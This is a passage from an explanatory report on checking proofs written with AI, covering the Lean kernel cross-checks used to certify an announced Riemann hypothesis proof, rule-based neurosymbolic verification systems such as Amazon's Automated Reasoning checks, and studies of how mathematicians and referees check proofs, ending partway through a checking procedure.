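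The proof assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent, but not that Lean's logic is, because the model establishes that. The proof therefore also addresses the suspicion that the logic itself is flawed, for example in its rules for complicated data types.

Using con-leche requires some trust beyond that assumption. The official Lean kernel checked the consistency proof, so a kernel bug could in theory have let a faulty proof through. For that to happen, Claude's proof would have to have triggered an undiscovered bug, by accident or otherwise, and other checkers can test the proof too. The theorem also covers only con-leche's code as written, so a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could make the running program behave differently. Trail of Bits had just shown that such bugs exist.

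To reduce this second risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for proving facts about Rust programs in Lean, to show that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. An error in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to occur in Rust's compiler as well, so a false proof would be unlikely to pass both programs. But con-ron relies on the same consistency theorem as con-leche, so their agreement is not evidence that the theorem is right. Nanoda and the official kernel do not depend on the theorem.

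Lean now includes all these checkers. The command `lake check` exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel inside a *sandbox*, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory.

### Four questions about a Lean proof

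Buzzard's post on Xena in November 2026 turned these precautions into a procedure. Before anyone relies on a Lean proof, especially one that an AI system wrote, somebody should ask:

1. Does the formal statement match the claim in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

For many papers in OpenAI's October release, nobody had yet worked through all four.

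The second question held up Buzzard's own review of the Fermat proof, even though it sounds trivial. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof. In early attempts, the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded on a platform that kept a graph of theorem statements, which showed them what to prove next and let them work in parallel. The finished proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems and is more than five times the size of Mathlib. It depends only on the three standard axioms, and an automatic comparison confirmed that its statement is the one in Mathlib.

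Buzzard put the 13 million lines in a sandbox on his own machine, since AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. The machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which few mathematicians or journals have, and the proof compiled on it.

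### The Riemann hypothesis

Eight days after Buzzard posted his questions, they were tested on an even larger proof. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It claims that every zero has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathlib already contained this statement. In slightly different notation, it is:

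```
∀ z : ℂ, riemannZeta z = 0 → z ≠ 1 →
  (∀ k : ℕ, z ≠ -2 * (k + 1)) → z.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if zeta is zero at a complex number *z*, and *z* is neither 1 nor a trivial zero, then the real part of *z* is 1/2. The number 1 is a special case because zeta has no value there in ordinary mathematics, though Lean assigns it one by convention. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the definition before there was any proof to check, so the first question was unusually easy to answer.

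On the second question, dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library and obtained the same exported proof file, so a hardware fault is an implausible explanation for the result. But the library used Lean 4.33.1, the last stable version with the fault that Trail of Bits found, so successful compilation could not settle that question.

The third question matters because a large library could contain a different definition under a familiar name. Lean's tool for checking this is Comparator. It takes a short "challenge" file containing the trusted statement and a placeholder for the proof; the library that is supposed to contain the proof; and a list of permitted axioms (Lean's package index gives an example). It checks that the library proves the same statement using only those axioms, and it runs the proof through at least one kernel. Here the challenge file imported only Mathlib. Comparator and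 a separate comparison tool in con-leche both found that the statements matched.

The fourth check used the exported proof, a file of about 61 gigabytes. Since the checkers only read this file, any malicious code in the Lean source could not interfere with them. It also didn't matter if a fault in Lean had corrupted the file while writing it, because the checkers would judge whatever was actually there. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, kept a log of the checks, some of which used Lean's compiled files instead. By the evening of November 20 he had these results:

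| Checker | Written in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | Accepted all 175,187 compiled files |
| nanoda | Rust | Accepted the export in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | Lean | Accepted all compiled files, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
| con-leche | Lean | Accepted the export in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |

The proof used only the three standard axioms. Older copies of con-leche and con-ron neither accepted nor rejected it because they did not support one of its data types. The newer con-leche in the table did support that type. The official kernel was still checking the full export that evening. By the next day, the two communities had reported that the official kernel, con-ron and several checkers by other programmers had accepted the export.

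Claude found the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to run his checks. Claude's involvement would be a serious problem if the evidence were Claude's opinion of the proof, but anyone can repeat the checks using the files, commands and digital fingerprints of each file that Sutherland published, and Bailey's nanoda has a separate origin. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records a second full set of checks at the University of Waterloo, which also used Claude Code and also found no errors.

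The certification could be wrong only if several checkers, written in at least three programming languages, all accepted an invalid proof, or if set theory with inaccessible cardinals is inconsistent. Neither is at all likely. The certification does not depend on anyone understanding the argument, and a later section discusses whether that matters.

### The cost of rechecking

Few proofs will get this much attention. The volunteers were motivated by a famous problem, and repeating the comparison takes about 100 gigabytes of memory, according to Sutherland's instructions. De Moura warns that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to the largest projects. One Lean proof already has more than 50 million lines, and some people are proposing libraries of over a billion lines. De Moura's team wants smaller export files and checkers that recheck only the parts of a library that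 have changed.

Shortening the proof also helps. On November 25 Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the Riemann proof that has the same theorem statements but is only about 76,000 lines long, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein ran Comparator on it with the official kernel, its hardened version, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. After five hours, all six had accepted it.

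## Deriving conclusions from rules of law, policy and science

Derivations from rules about the world tend to be much shorter than the proofs in the previous section, and a machine can check them just as well. But their axioms are less reliable than those of mathematics, which mathematicians rarely doubt. A legal rule may have exceptions, be unclear in borderline cases, or contradict another rule, and a scientific law may hold only approximately. A valid derivation can therefore reach a conclusion that a judge or a doctor would rightly reject.

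### Exceptions, borderline cases and conflicts

Suppose the managers of the charity scheme amend R1 to "every registered charity may apply for a grant, unless its accounts are overdue". Fernhill has a waiver, so it is registered, but its accounts are overdue. The old theorem, that every charity with a waiver may apply, now follows only for charities whose accounts are not overdue. Whenever a rule changes, somebody has to recheck every conclusion that depended on it.

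The word "unless" is also hard to translate. Suppose nobody has recorded whether the accounts of Millbrook, another charity with a waiver, are overdue. In classical logic we can't conclude that Millbrook may apply without first showing that its accounts are not overdue. In Prolog, a programming language based on logic, the usual way of writing "unless" treats an exception as false if the program cannot prove it. The program would conclude that Millbrook may apply, and withdraw the conclusion if somebody later recorded that the accounts were overdue.

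Lawyers often reason as the Prolog program does, applying a general rule until someone establishes an exception. Logicians call this *defeasible reasoning*. Catala, a programming language for statutes, has it built in, as An, Bayless and colleagues (2025) note in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Neither this approach nor requiring proof that no exception applies is always right. Assuming there is no exception does little harm when it lets a charity apply with incomplete records, but it would be dangerous in a rule about giving a drug "unless the patient is allergic". The people responsible for the rules, not the model that translates them, should decide which approach to use.

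"Overdue" also has borderline cases, such as a charity whose regulator has allowed it two more weeks. The formal version must classify its accounts as overdue or not, so the translator has to settle a question that the managers may never have considered. Such problems are common even in test data. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system for translating requirements into a logic of events over time. An audit of the standard benchmarks for this task found ambiguities and inconsistencies that led to the removal of 48% of the data. For driving law, the main obstacle was a gap between the law's vocabulary and the basic statements available in the formal language.

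Rules from different sources may contradict one another. Lawyers have ways of deciding which rule prevails, for example by preferring the more specific one, but classical logic has none. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* describes a system that found 92 contradictions in a test on 940 statements about medication safety, 712 of them inferred from the rest. The system uses a paraconsistent logic, so the contradictions did not make every statement derivable, but a pharmacist would still have to find out which of two contradictory statements was true.

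In science, a valid derivation can reach a false conclusion because a law leaves something out. If falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, a feather dropped from 100 metres lands after about 4.5 seconds. A real feather takes longer because of air resistance, which the law ignores. Many medical generalisations hold only for most patients, and these can't be chained together like strict rules. Suppose 80% of patients with a bacterial infection have a high white-cell count, and 80% of patients with a high count have a fever. It's still possible that no infected patient has a fever, because the infected patients with high counts may all be among the 20% of high-count patients who don't have one.

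### From approved rules to a verdict

Systems that apply written rules with a language model usually work in five steps, and only one of them can safely run without a human check:

1. People with authority over the subject approve the rules in ordinary language. They must confirm that the text is current and that it includes the exceptions.
2. A model translates the rules into logic. An expert must check the translation, because every later verdict depends on it.
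3. A model translates the case, or a claim about it, into the same logical vocabulary. Someone must check that the facts are right and that the vocabulary covers everything relevant.
4. A program called a *solver* works out whether the claim follows from the rules and the facts. This step is mechanical.
5. A model explains the result. Someone should compare the explanation with the rules that the solver used.

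Amazon sells a system of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks, to companies that want to check a chatbot's answers against their own policies. An and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, describe how it works. A model translates the policy one passage at a time, and the system then merges variables that have similar descriptions. Experts can read the resulting rules as code or in structured English. The English comes from fixed templates, so a model cannot introduce new mistakes into it. When the chatbot answers a question, three models separately translate the exchange, and by default the system reaches a verdict only if their translations agree.

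The solver checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. If the rules, the facts and the opposite of a claim cannot all hold, the claim follows. If they can, the solver gives a situation in which the claim is false.

An and colleagues illustrate this with a park that charges $50 for admission, or 75% of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but any discount adds a $10 fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the admission in credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar and come in multiples of five, but using credits limits the discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies to the "final expense". A visitor over 65 with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and a chatbot answers that it isn't.

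The solver found a cheaper option than paying entirely in cash, which would cost $35.75. With credits, the admission comes to $38.125, but the visitor can buy 15 credits for $9 and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash. The total is $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax. Two Claude models accepted the original answer, which looks right if you consider only the cash price.

This verdict depends on taking "final expense" to mean what the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the full admission of $38.125, the total would be $35.94 and the chatbot's answer would be correct. The solver cannot determine which reading the park intended, so someone at the park has to say.

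### How well Amazon's system works

In its announcement *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, promised "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct answers. An and colleagues' own evaluation found more mixed results. They tested the system on 1,689 items, of which 1,131 were correct, and compared it with a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that simply judged each item.

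| Method | Correct items approved | Incorrect items approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's system, all three translations agree | 169 (15%) | 10 | 5.6% |
| Amazon's system, one translation | 317 (28%) | 27 | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 400 (35%) | 35 | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 622 (55%) | 49 | 7.3% |

An and colleagues report a "soundness" of 99.4% for the strictest setting. This is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, so a system that never approved anything would score 100%. The share of approvals that were wrong matters more to someone who receives an approved answer, and it was about one in 18. For the model with extended thinking it was about one in 14, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and that model approved more than three times as many correct items. The strictest setting's accuracy,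 in the ordinary sense, was 42%, because it withheld approval from most of the correct items.

A cautious system may still be the right choice for a hospital or a bank. Amazon's system also returns the rules behind each approval, which gives a reviewer something to check that a model's judgement alone does not.

An approval covers only what the variables capture, as AWS warns in *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* Its example is a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim permission to hand in homework late. If no variable records whether the note is genuine, the system may approve the claim.

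### Translating a company's rules at Siemens

Goyal, Kamath and Shyam Sunder (2026) describe a similar project at Siemens in *Automating AI Risk Profiling with LLM-Engineered OWL Axioms and Reasoning*. Siemens assesses its AI projects with 33 yes-or-no questions and 63 rules that turn the answers into a list of hazards. One rule flags a risk of hallucination if a system contains an AI model and produces text, audio, images or video. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated the rules into OWL, a standard language for describing categories and relations, and a program called HermiT derived the conclusions. Experts designed test cases, decided what to do when the model's output conflicted with HermiT's, and checked how the model had matched the questions to OWL terms.

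Every axiom needed at least one correction. The model's first design used the same name for a category and for an individual hazard, and HermiT rejected it as inconsistent. The next design was consistent, but it wrongly implied that a chatbot with a risk of hallucination was itself a kind of hallucination hazard. The final design linked the chatbot to the hazard instead.

HermiT could not detect every mistake. In one case the model described a system's output with a general term instead of "text", so the rules about text never applied. HermiT correctly reported that no hazard followed from this description. Only someone who expected a hazard would notice that it was missing.

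Goyal and colleagues encoded 50 of the rules and tried them on two projects. An invented personnel chatbot triggered 42 hazards, and a real voice assistant triggered 11. The team compared the results for 15 representative rules with expert assessments and found no errors. But the chatbot was supposed to trigger all 15, so a program that flagged every hazard would also have scored perfectly on it. Only eight comparisons, all from the voice assistant, could have revealed a false alarm. The result is encouraging but is weak evidence of how the system would perform on hundreds of projects.

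### Asking a model to supply the rules

Siemens already had rules that its experts used. In *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Generated Formal Knowledge*, Haurel, Brun and d'Aquin (2026) tried the harder task of having a model supply the medical knowledge as well. They gave Cogito 14B, a small reasoning model, 100 diagnosis problems and had it write a Prolog program to solve each one.

None of the 100 programs reached an appropriate conclusion. Nineteen were too malformed for Prolog to load, 23 failed when they ran, and the other 58 gave wrong answers. Some contained rules that would produce the same diagnosis whatever the patient's symptoms. Such a rule can look like medical knowledge if it is tested only on the patient the model wrote it for.

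A score of exactly zero is a little suspicious. When a program returned a diagnosis, it matched the model's own written answer about 71% of the time, by GPT-4o's grading. So either the written answers were also wrong in all the matching cases, or the grading was too strict. Much stronger models than Cogito 14B exist, so the experiment doesn't show that the task is impossible. Haurel and colleagues suggest further training and point out that some subjects need probabilities instead of strict rules.

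### Signs of a bad translation

Experts could save time if they knew which translations were likely to be wrong. In *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of such errors. They had five models answer questions from four reasoning benchmarks, both directly and by writing a formal version of each question for a solver.

Using a solver helped some models and hurt others. On ProofWriter, whose questions state all their premises, it raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite from 41% to 75% but lowered that of DeepSeek-R1 from 94% to 49%. On FOLIO, another logic benchmark, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 94.5% to 50%. The solver's deductions were presumably correct, so the losses probably came from the translations.

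Ganguly and colleagues then had models translate the same question several times and measured how much the grammar of the formulas varied, because a model that has understood a question should write similar formulas each time. To test how well this measure detects wrong translations, they calculated the probability that it rates a wrong translation as more uncertain than a correct one. Guessing would give 0.5. On ProofWriter, the probability was 0.93 for o3-mini but only 0.54 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

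The 0.93 is weaker evidence than it looks because, judging from the other figures for that test, only about 1% of the answers were wrong, or roughly one error in a sample of 100. On StrategyQA, a benchmark of general knowledge with many more errors, the measure scored 0.74 for o3-mini. Combining all the measures gave scores of 0.76 to 0.79 in the three tests with a substantial number of errors. Those scores are good enough to decide which translations an expert should read first, but not to leave any unread.

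Another approach is to translate a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, and then have a solver compare the two formal versions. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tested this on 150 Texas traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. A difference between the versions means there is an error somewhere, but the first translation may still be wrong when they agree, because models sometimes add axioms that a legal text does not contain. An accurate English version of the faulty formula would include the added axiom, and so would the second formula. A reviewer should therefore compare the English version with the statute itself.

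### Explaining conflicts that do not exist

A fluent explanation can make a bad translation more convincing. Xu and colleagues applied Δ1, the program that fills in a fixed template with the names of conditions, to examples from health care, compliance and contracts. In their medical text, a patient with a bacterial infection "tends to" have a high white-cell count, a patient with a high count "often" has a fever, and a patient with both a fever and an infection "typically" needs antibiotics. The system turned these statements into strict rules and added a rule, absent from the text, that the four conditions can never all hold.

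The medical rules in the text don't conflict, because a patient who has an infection, a high count and a fever, and who needs antibiotics, satisfies all of them. The contradiction that Xu and colleagues attribute to the rules comes entirely from the template.

The explanations nevertheless include recommended repairs, such as requiring a confirmatory test before prescribing antibiotics. In a compliance example, the model's explanation is that the right under European privacy law to move one's data conflicts with an American law on health records. The derivation is not evidence that the recommendation is sensible or that the laws conflict, though both may be true. A compliance officer who heard that a sound theorem prover had found the conflict could easily be misled.

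Explanations can be more reliable if a program checks them. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) studied the rules that determine who may do what in a cloud-computing system, and found that models explained them fluently but imprecisely. The paper's tool derives an exact description of the permitted requests and has a model simplify it. The tool then measures how closely the simplified version matches the exact one, and shows the exact one if the match is too poor. In a user study, the tool raised reviewers' accuracy on the hardest task from 39% to 93%.

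### Testing the rules themselves

Even a perfect translation and explanation don't help if the approved rules are wrong. Reviewers can test the rules much as scientists test a theory, by deriving consequences and checking them against what they already know.

A solver can check whether a set of rules is consistent, but rules can pass this test and still conflict when applied to a particular case. The extra rule in the first section, that no charity under investigation may apply, led to a contradiction only once the records on Oakfield were added. A better test is to add an example of each kind of case the rules should cover and check again. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) presents a tool that looks for contradictions, rules whose conditions can never occur, and sentences with several plausible readings. In a published specification for haemodialysis,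 the tool flagged two of 64 requirements as redundant.

Experts can also find the charity conflict by reading the rules' consequences. The original R1 and the added rule together imply that no registered charity is under investigation. Each rule looks reasonable alone, but anyone who works for the scheme knows that this conclusion is false. The derivation is valid, so at least one of the rules needs to change, though the derivation doesn't show which.

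Reviewers can look for missing rules by having the solver produce situations that the rules allow and checking whether any should be impossible. Amazon's system can generate such situations. Given the original charity rules, a solver might produce a case like Oakfield's, in which a charity may apply while under investigation.

Boundary cases are especially useful. The park gives its discount to visitors with an "age greater than 65". Someone who turned 65 six months ago qualifies if the system stores their age as 65.5, but not if it stores ages as whole numbers. Yes-or-no conditions have boundaries too. Testers don't need to try all of the more than 8 billion possible combinations of answers to Siemens' 33 questions. They could write two test cases for each rule, one that just meets its conditions and one that misses by a single answer. These 126 cases would probably catch far more mistakes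 than two projects can.

Few people can do all of this alone. Vandevelde (2025) writes in *On the Role of Domain Experts in LLM-based Knowledge Formalization* that experts in a subject usually can't read formal logic, while the engineers who can don't know the subject well enough to notice mistakes. He recommends interactive tools that let experts try out the rules. In his example, a driver needs either a full permit, available from age 18, or a learner's permit, available from 16. An expert who enters an age of 15 learns that driving is not allowed and can request an explanation. An expert who enters a 16-year-old with a learner's permit might notice that these rules let learners drive alone.

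Vandevelde also suggests translating rules into a restricted form of English with an exact logical meaning, and working through a long text one article at a time. Both make the expert's job easier but have risks. In the restricted English, a permit "requires" an age of at least 18, and a hurried reader might take this to mean that every 18-year-old has one. Checking articles separately will miss conflicts between them, so someone also has to test the combined rules. Vandevelde's position paper does not measure how many mistakes experts would find, but he reports that one such tool has helped people validate rule bases of up to 1,600 lines.

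When an expert rejects a conclusion, the cause may be a false rule or a different understanding of a word. *Neurosymbolic knowledge engineering with natural language* proposes having models give reasons for their classifications, which helps to tell which it is. Two reviewers who disagree about whether a charity has filed its accounts can check the records, but if they disagree about whether accounts filed during an extension are "overdue", the managers have to decide what the rule means.

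## What expert readers detect, and how to check a proof for rigour

About 400 of the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 had no machine check of their main result, so a person has to check whether each step follows. Reviewers call a written proof *rigorous* if every step could be expanded into applications of the allowed rules and a competent reader could fill every gap.

A published proof about the divisors of a number *n* has a gap that is easy to fill. It assumes that *n* leaves remainder 3 on division by 4, then states without giving a reason that *n* is not a perfect square. An even square is a multiple of 4, and an odd square has the form (2k + 1)² = 4(k² + k) + 1, so squares leave remainder 0 or 1. The gap is harmless because filling it takes only a little algebra and no new idea. If filling it required a theorem that nobody had proved, the proof would not be rigorous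 at that point, even if the author presented the claim as obvious.

### Where experts agree and disagree

Mathematicians mostly agree on whether short proofs are valid. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, asked eight research mathematicians to think aloud while judging up to eight arguments in number theory, a field in which none of them did research. On six of the arguments, everyone who reached a verdict agreed. On another, seven accepted the proof and one rejected it because its first three lines were awkwardly written.

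The eight mathematicians disagreed about the remaining argument, a student's proof that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is *n*. The student writes n × n = 3x and concludes at once that 3 divides *n*. This follows from the theorem that if a prime divides a product, it divides one of the factors, and all eight noticed that the theorem would fill the gap. But nobody had told them whether students on that course were allowed to use it. Five judged the proof invalid, two judged it valid and one declined to say. Reviewers of a derivation from a fixed axiom base are better off, because they can look up whether the theorem is in the base or already derived from it.

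Weber (2015) described proof as a *cluster concept*, a concept with several features that usually occur together. For example, a typical proof convinces its readers, who can survey it and fill its gaps. On this view, experts should disagree most about arguments that have only some of the features. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, tested this by showing five arguments to 94 mathematicians. As Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) summarise the results, 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% accepted a purely visual one. More than 98% agreed on the other three, which were two textbook proofs and an argument from examples alone.

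However, experts can disagree about a proof even when its subject is conventional. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) showed an argument from undergraduate calculus to 109 research mathematicians, who disagreed substantially about whether it was valid. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians, and those who rejected it were more confident. Most of those who accepted it kept to their verdict after hearing an objection that other mathematicians had raised, so they probably had a different standard for what an author may leave out, rather than having missed a fault.

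Other disagreements come from oversights. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants gave students' solutions the same grade for quality about 87% of the time, and when they differed, it was often because one had missed an error. Two reviewers who disagree should therefore start by naming the line that one of them rejects. If the other reviewer sees the problem at once, it was an oversight. If not, they disagree about how much detail the proof needs, and writing out the missing detail is usually the quickest way to settle that.

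### How mathematicians read a proof

Weber's eight mathematicians read 225 assertions whose validity they could reasonably judge. The table shows what they did with them.

| Response to an assertion | Number |
|---|---|
| Accepted it at once, without comment | 122 |
| Accepted it after working out a proof | 15 |
| Accepted it for an informal reason | 33 |
| Accepted it after trying examples | 19 |
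| Accepted it on some other ground | 10 |
| Rejected it | 20 |
| Could not decide | 6 |

The mathematicians accepted 199 assertions and worked out a proof of only 15. Many of the others were obvious, but some were not. One mathematician accepted that *n* was not a perfect square after squaring 5, 6, 7, 8 and 24 and seeing only remainders of 0 and 1. Another had to judge whether 3^a + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 for every even number *a*, and moved on after trying a = 2 and getting 10. Both claims are true, but a reader who checks this way would also accept a false claim that holds in the cases tried.

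Weber suggests that mathematicians may see how to turn an example into a proof without bothering to do it, or may accept a step because they think it very likely to be true. In seven of the 19 cases, the mathematician noticed that the reasoning about one number would work for any other, which fits the first explanation. The single calculation with a = 2 fits it less well. The mathematicians also spent at most 20 minutes on a proof, and might take more care over a paper they had weeks to read.

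Seven of the eight mathematicians checked the structure of an argument before its individual lines. When one proof began by assuming what it was meant to prove, one of them rejected it on the second line. Several said they read a whole proof for the overall argument before going back to the details.

Eye-tracking experiments cast doubt on that last claim. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, recorded experts' eye movements as they read whole research papers and found no evidence of skimming. They had found something similar in 2012, when 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates judged six short proofs. On average, the mathematicians were halfway through their reading time when they first looked at the last line. One mathematician said afterwards that she would normally scan a proof first, but her eye movements showed that she had not. Reviewers'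 memories of how they read a proof are therefore a poor record of what they checked.

In the 2012 experiment, the mathematicians' eyes moved between lines about 50% more often than the students' did, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines. The difference was largest where a line needed a reason that the proof left out. One proof relied on the false claim that any number that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor, 3, leaves remainder 3. All the mathematicians rejected the proof, but only 55% of the students did.

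### What journal referees check

A mathematics journal usually asks only one referee to check a paper. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) reports a survey of 27 journal editors, 13 of whom replied. Six editors thought that a referee should check every proof in detail, and five thought that checking some of them was enough. On average, the editors estimated that 52% of referees do a good job of checking correctness. Thirteen editors are too few to represent the field, but if their answers are roughly right, publication is weak evidence that anyone has checked a particular lemma.

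*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on 95 interviews, mostly with journal editors, and more than 100 referee reports. Referees seldom read line by line. They look for the few places where the difficulty must lie, which an expert often knows in advance. One interviewee described opening a 70-page paper at page 37 because the hard part of the proof had to be there. Another had read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, thought it excellent, and simply believed the rest.

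Referees read more closely when a result seems too strong for the methods used to prove it, or when the write-up suddenly becomes careless. They also consider the author's record, though they trust an author mainly in the author's own area. This is a sensible way to spend the eight to ten hours that the interviewees said a paper takes them on average.

Referees rarely find an outright mistake. More often, they find a step they cannot follow, and nobody knows at first whether the fault lies with the proof or the reader. While refereeing Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Nick Katz kept emailing Wiles questions, most of which Wiles answered easily. One of them exposed a fundamental flaw, which Katz had missed when he heard Wiles lecture on the proof. Asking why a step follows can evidently reveal errors that a reader would miss when only looking for mistakes.

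Referees were unable to check all of the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about sphere packing. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced the proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed 12 referees. According to Cambridge University Press' *Proving the Kepler Conjecture*, they checked many parts carefully and found no errors, but after years of work they lacked the time and energy to check everything. A Nature article reprinted by the National Academies quotes a letter in which the editor told Hales that the referees had "not been able to certify the correctness of the proof" and never would be. The full proof did not appear until 2006, a delay that *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* attributes to the difficulty of verifying a complex computer proof.

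The referees were reportedly 99% certain that the proof was correct, and it was. But finding no errors in the parts one has checked doesn't rule out errors in the rest. If one of a proof's 100 lemmas is false and the referees check 80 at random, they have a 20% chance of not checking the false one.

### Reading proofs that a model wrote

Experts have graded thousands of proofs by language models, but no experiment seems to have tested whether they miss more errors in these than in proofs by people. The grading does show how closely experts agree. In *GTBench* (2026), three experts graded models' proofs in graph theory. The agreement between two of them was 0.57 when the models answered directly and 0.52 when the models had to reason step by step first. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

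That is only moderate agreement. The judges in the Open Proof Corpus agreed more often and would score about 0.8 on the same scale, perhaps partly because they could often consult a known solution. Scores on this scale also tend to be low when nearly all the answers are of one kind, and most of the models in *GTBench* seldom produced a correct proof.

Reviewers who begin with a proof's structure can miss the errors in those proofs. On two of the theorems, the models typically chose the right strategy, such as applying a standard theorem about matchings, but made logical mistakes in carrying it out. Checking only the strategy would not have revealed those mistakes.

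Experts' doubt is not a reliable warning either. Dekoninck and colleagues let the judges of the Open Proof Corpus mark a verdict as uncertain, and the judges did so for less than 3% of the proofs. If about 5% of verdicts were wrong, as disagreements between judges suggest, then the judges recorded no doubt about at least two fifths of their mistakes. The judges said that a model's summary of each proof helped them find errors (the next section discusses such aids).

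Several signs that referees rely on are probably weaker in a model's writing. People often become vague when they are unsure, but a model can write an invalid step as smoothly as a valid one. A model's track record is also harder to use as evidence than a person's, because a model that has settled a famous problem may still fail on an easier one. Models do show some signs of trouble of their own, such as the irrelevant citations that Gemini produced when it seemed to be stuck.

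Gaps are also harder to interpret in a model's proof. Geist and colleagues use the philosopher Don Fallis's term *untraversed gap* for a step whose details the author has never checked. Mathematicians leave such gaps too, but a good mathematician who writes "it easily follows" has usually worked out the details or could do so. A model may write the phrase because proofs often contain it at that point.

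Six of Weber's eight mathematicians said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's. When a step looks odd, they tend to assume that the student is wrong but that the colleague has a reason worth finding. Neither assumption suits a model's proof. The first may lead a reader to reject a correct but unfamiliar idea, and the second may lead a reader to invent the missing reason and give the proof credit for it.

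### A procedure for checking

A reviewer can avoid deciding how far to trust the author by checking every proof in the same way. The procedure is easiest to follow with an example. This argument is meant to show that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 on division by 4:

1. Suppose that only finitely many primes leave remainder 1, and call them p₁, p₂, …, p_k.
2. Let N = 4p₁p₂…p_k + 1.
3. N leaves remainder 1 on division by 4.
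4. So N has a prime factor *q* that leaves remainder 1.
5. Then *q* is one of p₁, p₂, …, p_k, so it divides 4p₁p₂…p_k.
6. So *q* divides the difference between N and 4p₁p₂…p_k, which is 1. No prime divides 1, so the supposition is false.

Line 4 relies on the false claim that misled many of the students. The mistake is easy to make because almost the same argument, with N = 4p₁p₂…p_k − 1, correctly proves that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. A reader who remembers that proof may recognise the pattern and stop checking.

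The procedure has seven steps:

1. **Fix the statement.** Write down the claim and its definitions before reading the proof, and compare them with what the last line establishes. This catches a proof that has drifted to an easier claim, for example that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 or 3, which says only that there are infinitely many odd primes.
2. **List the premises.** Include the unstated ones, and find each in the axiom base or among the theorems already derived from it. This catches hidden premises. Line 4 needs the premise that every number above 1 that leaves remainder 1 has a prime factor that does so too, and the reviewer will not find that theorem anywhere.
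3. **Draw the dependency graph.** Draw a point for each lemma and an arrow from it to every result that uses it. A loop means that the argument is circular. If no arrow leaves one of the theorem's own assumptions, either the theorem is true without that assumption or the proof has overlooked something. Start with the lemmas on which most depends, because if one of them fails, there is no point yet in reading what rests on it. In the example, lines 5 and 6 both rest on line 4.
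4. **Check each cited result.** Find the original statement and confirm that all its conditions hold. This catches theorems that the author has misapplied or made up. The example uses the theorem that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, which does apply, since N is at least 5.
5. **Try small and extreme cases.** This catches false generalisations and forgotten cases such as 0 or an empty list. If 5 were the only prime that left remainder 1, N would be 21, which is 3 × 7, and both factors leave remainder 3. One such case is enough to refute line 4, though any number of successes would not have proved it.
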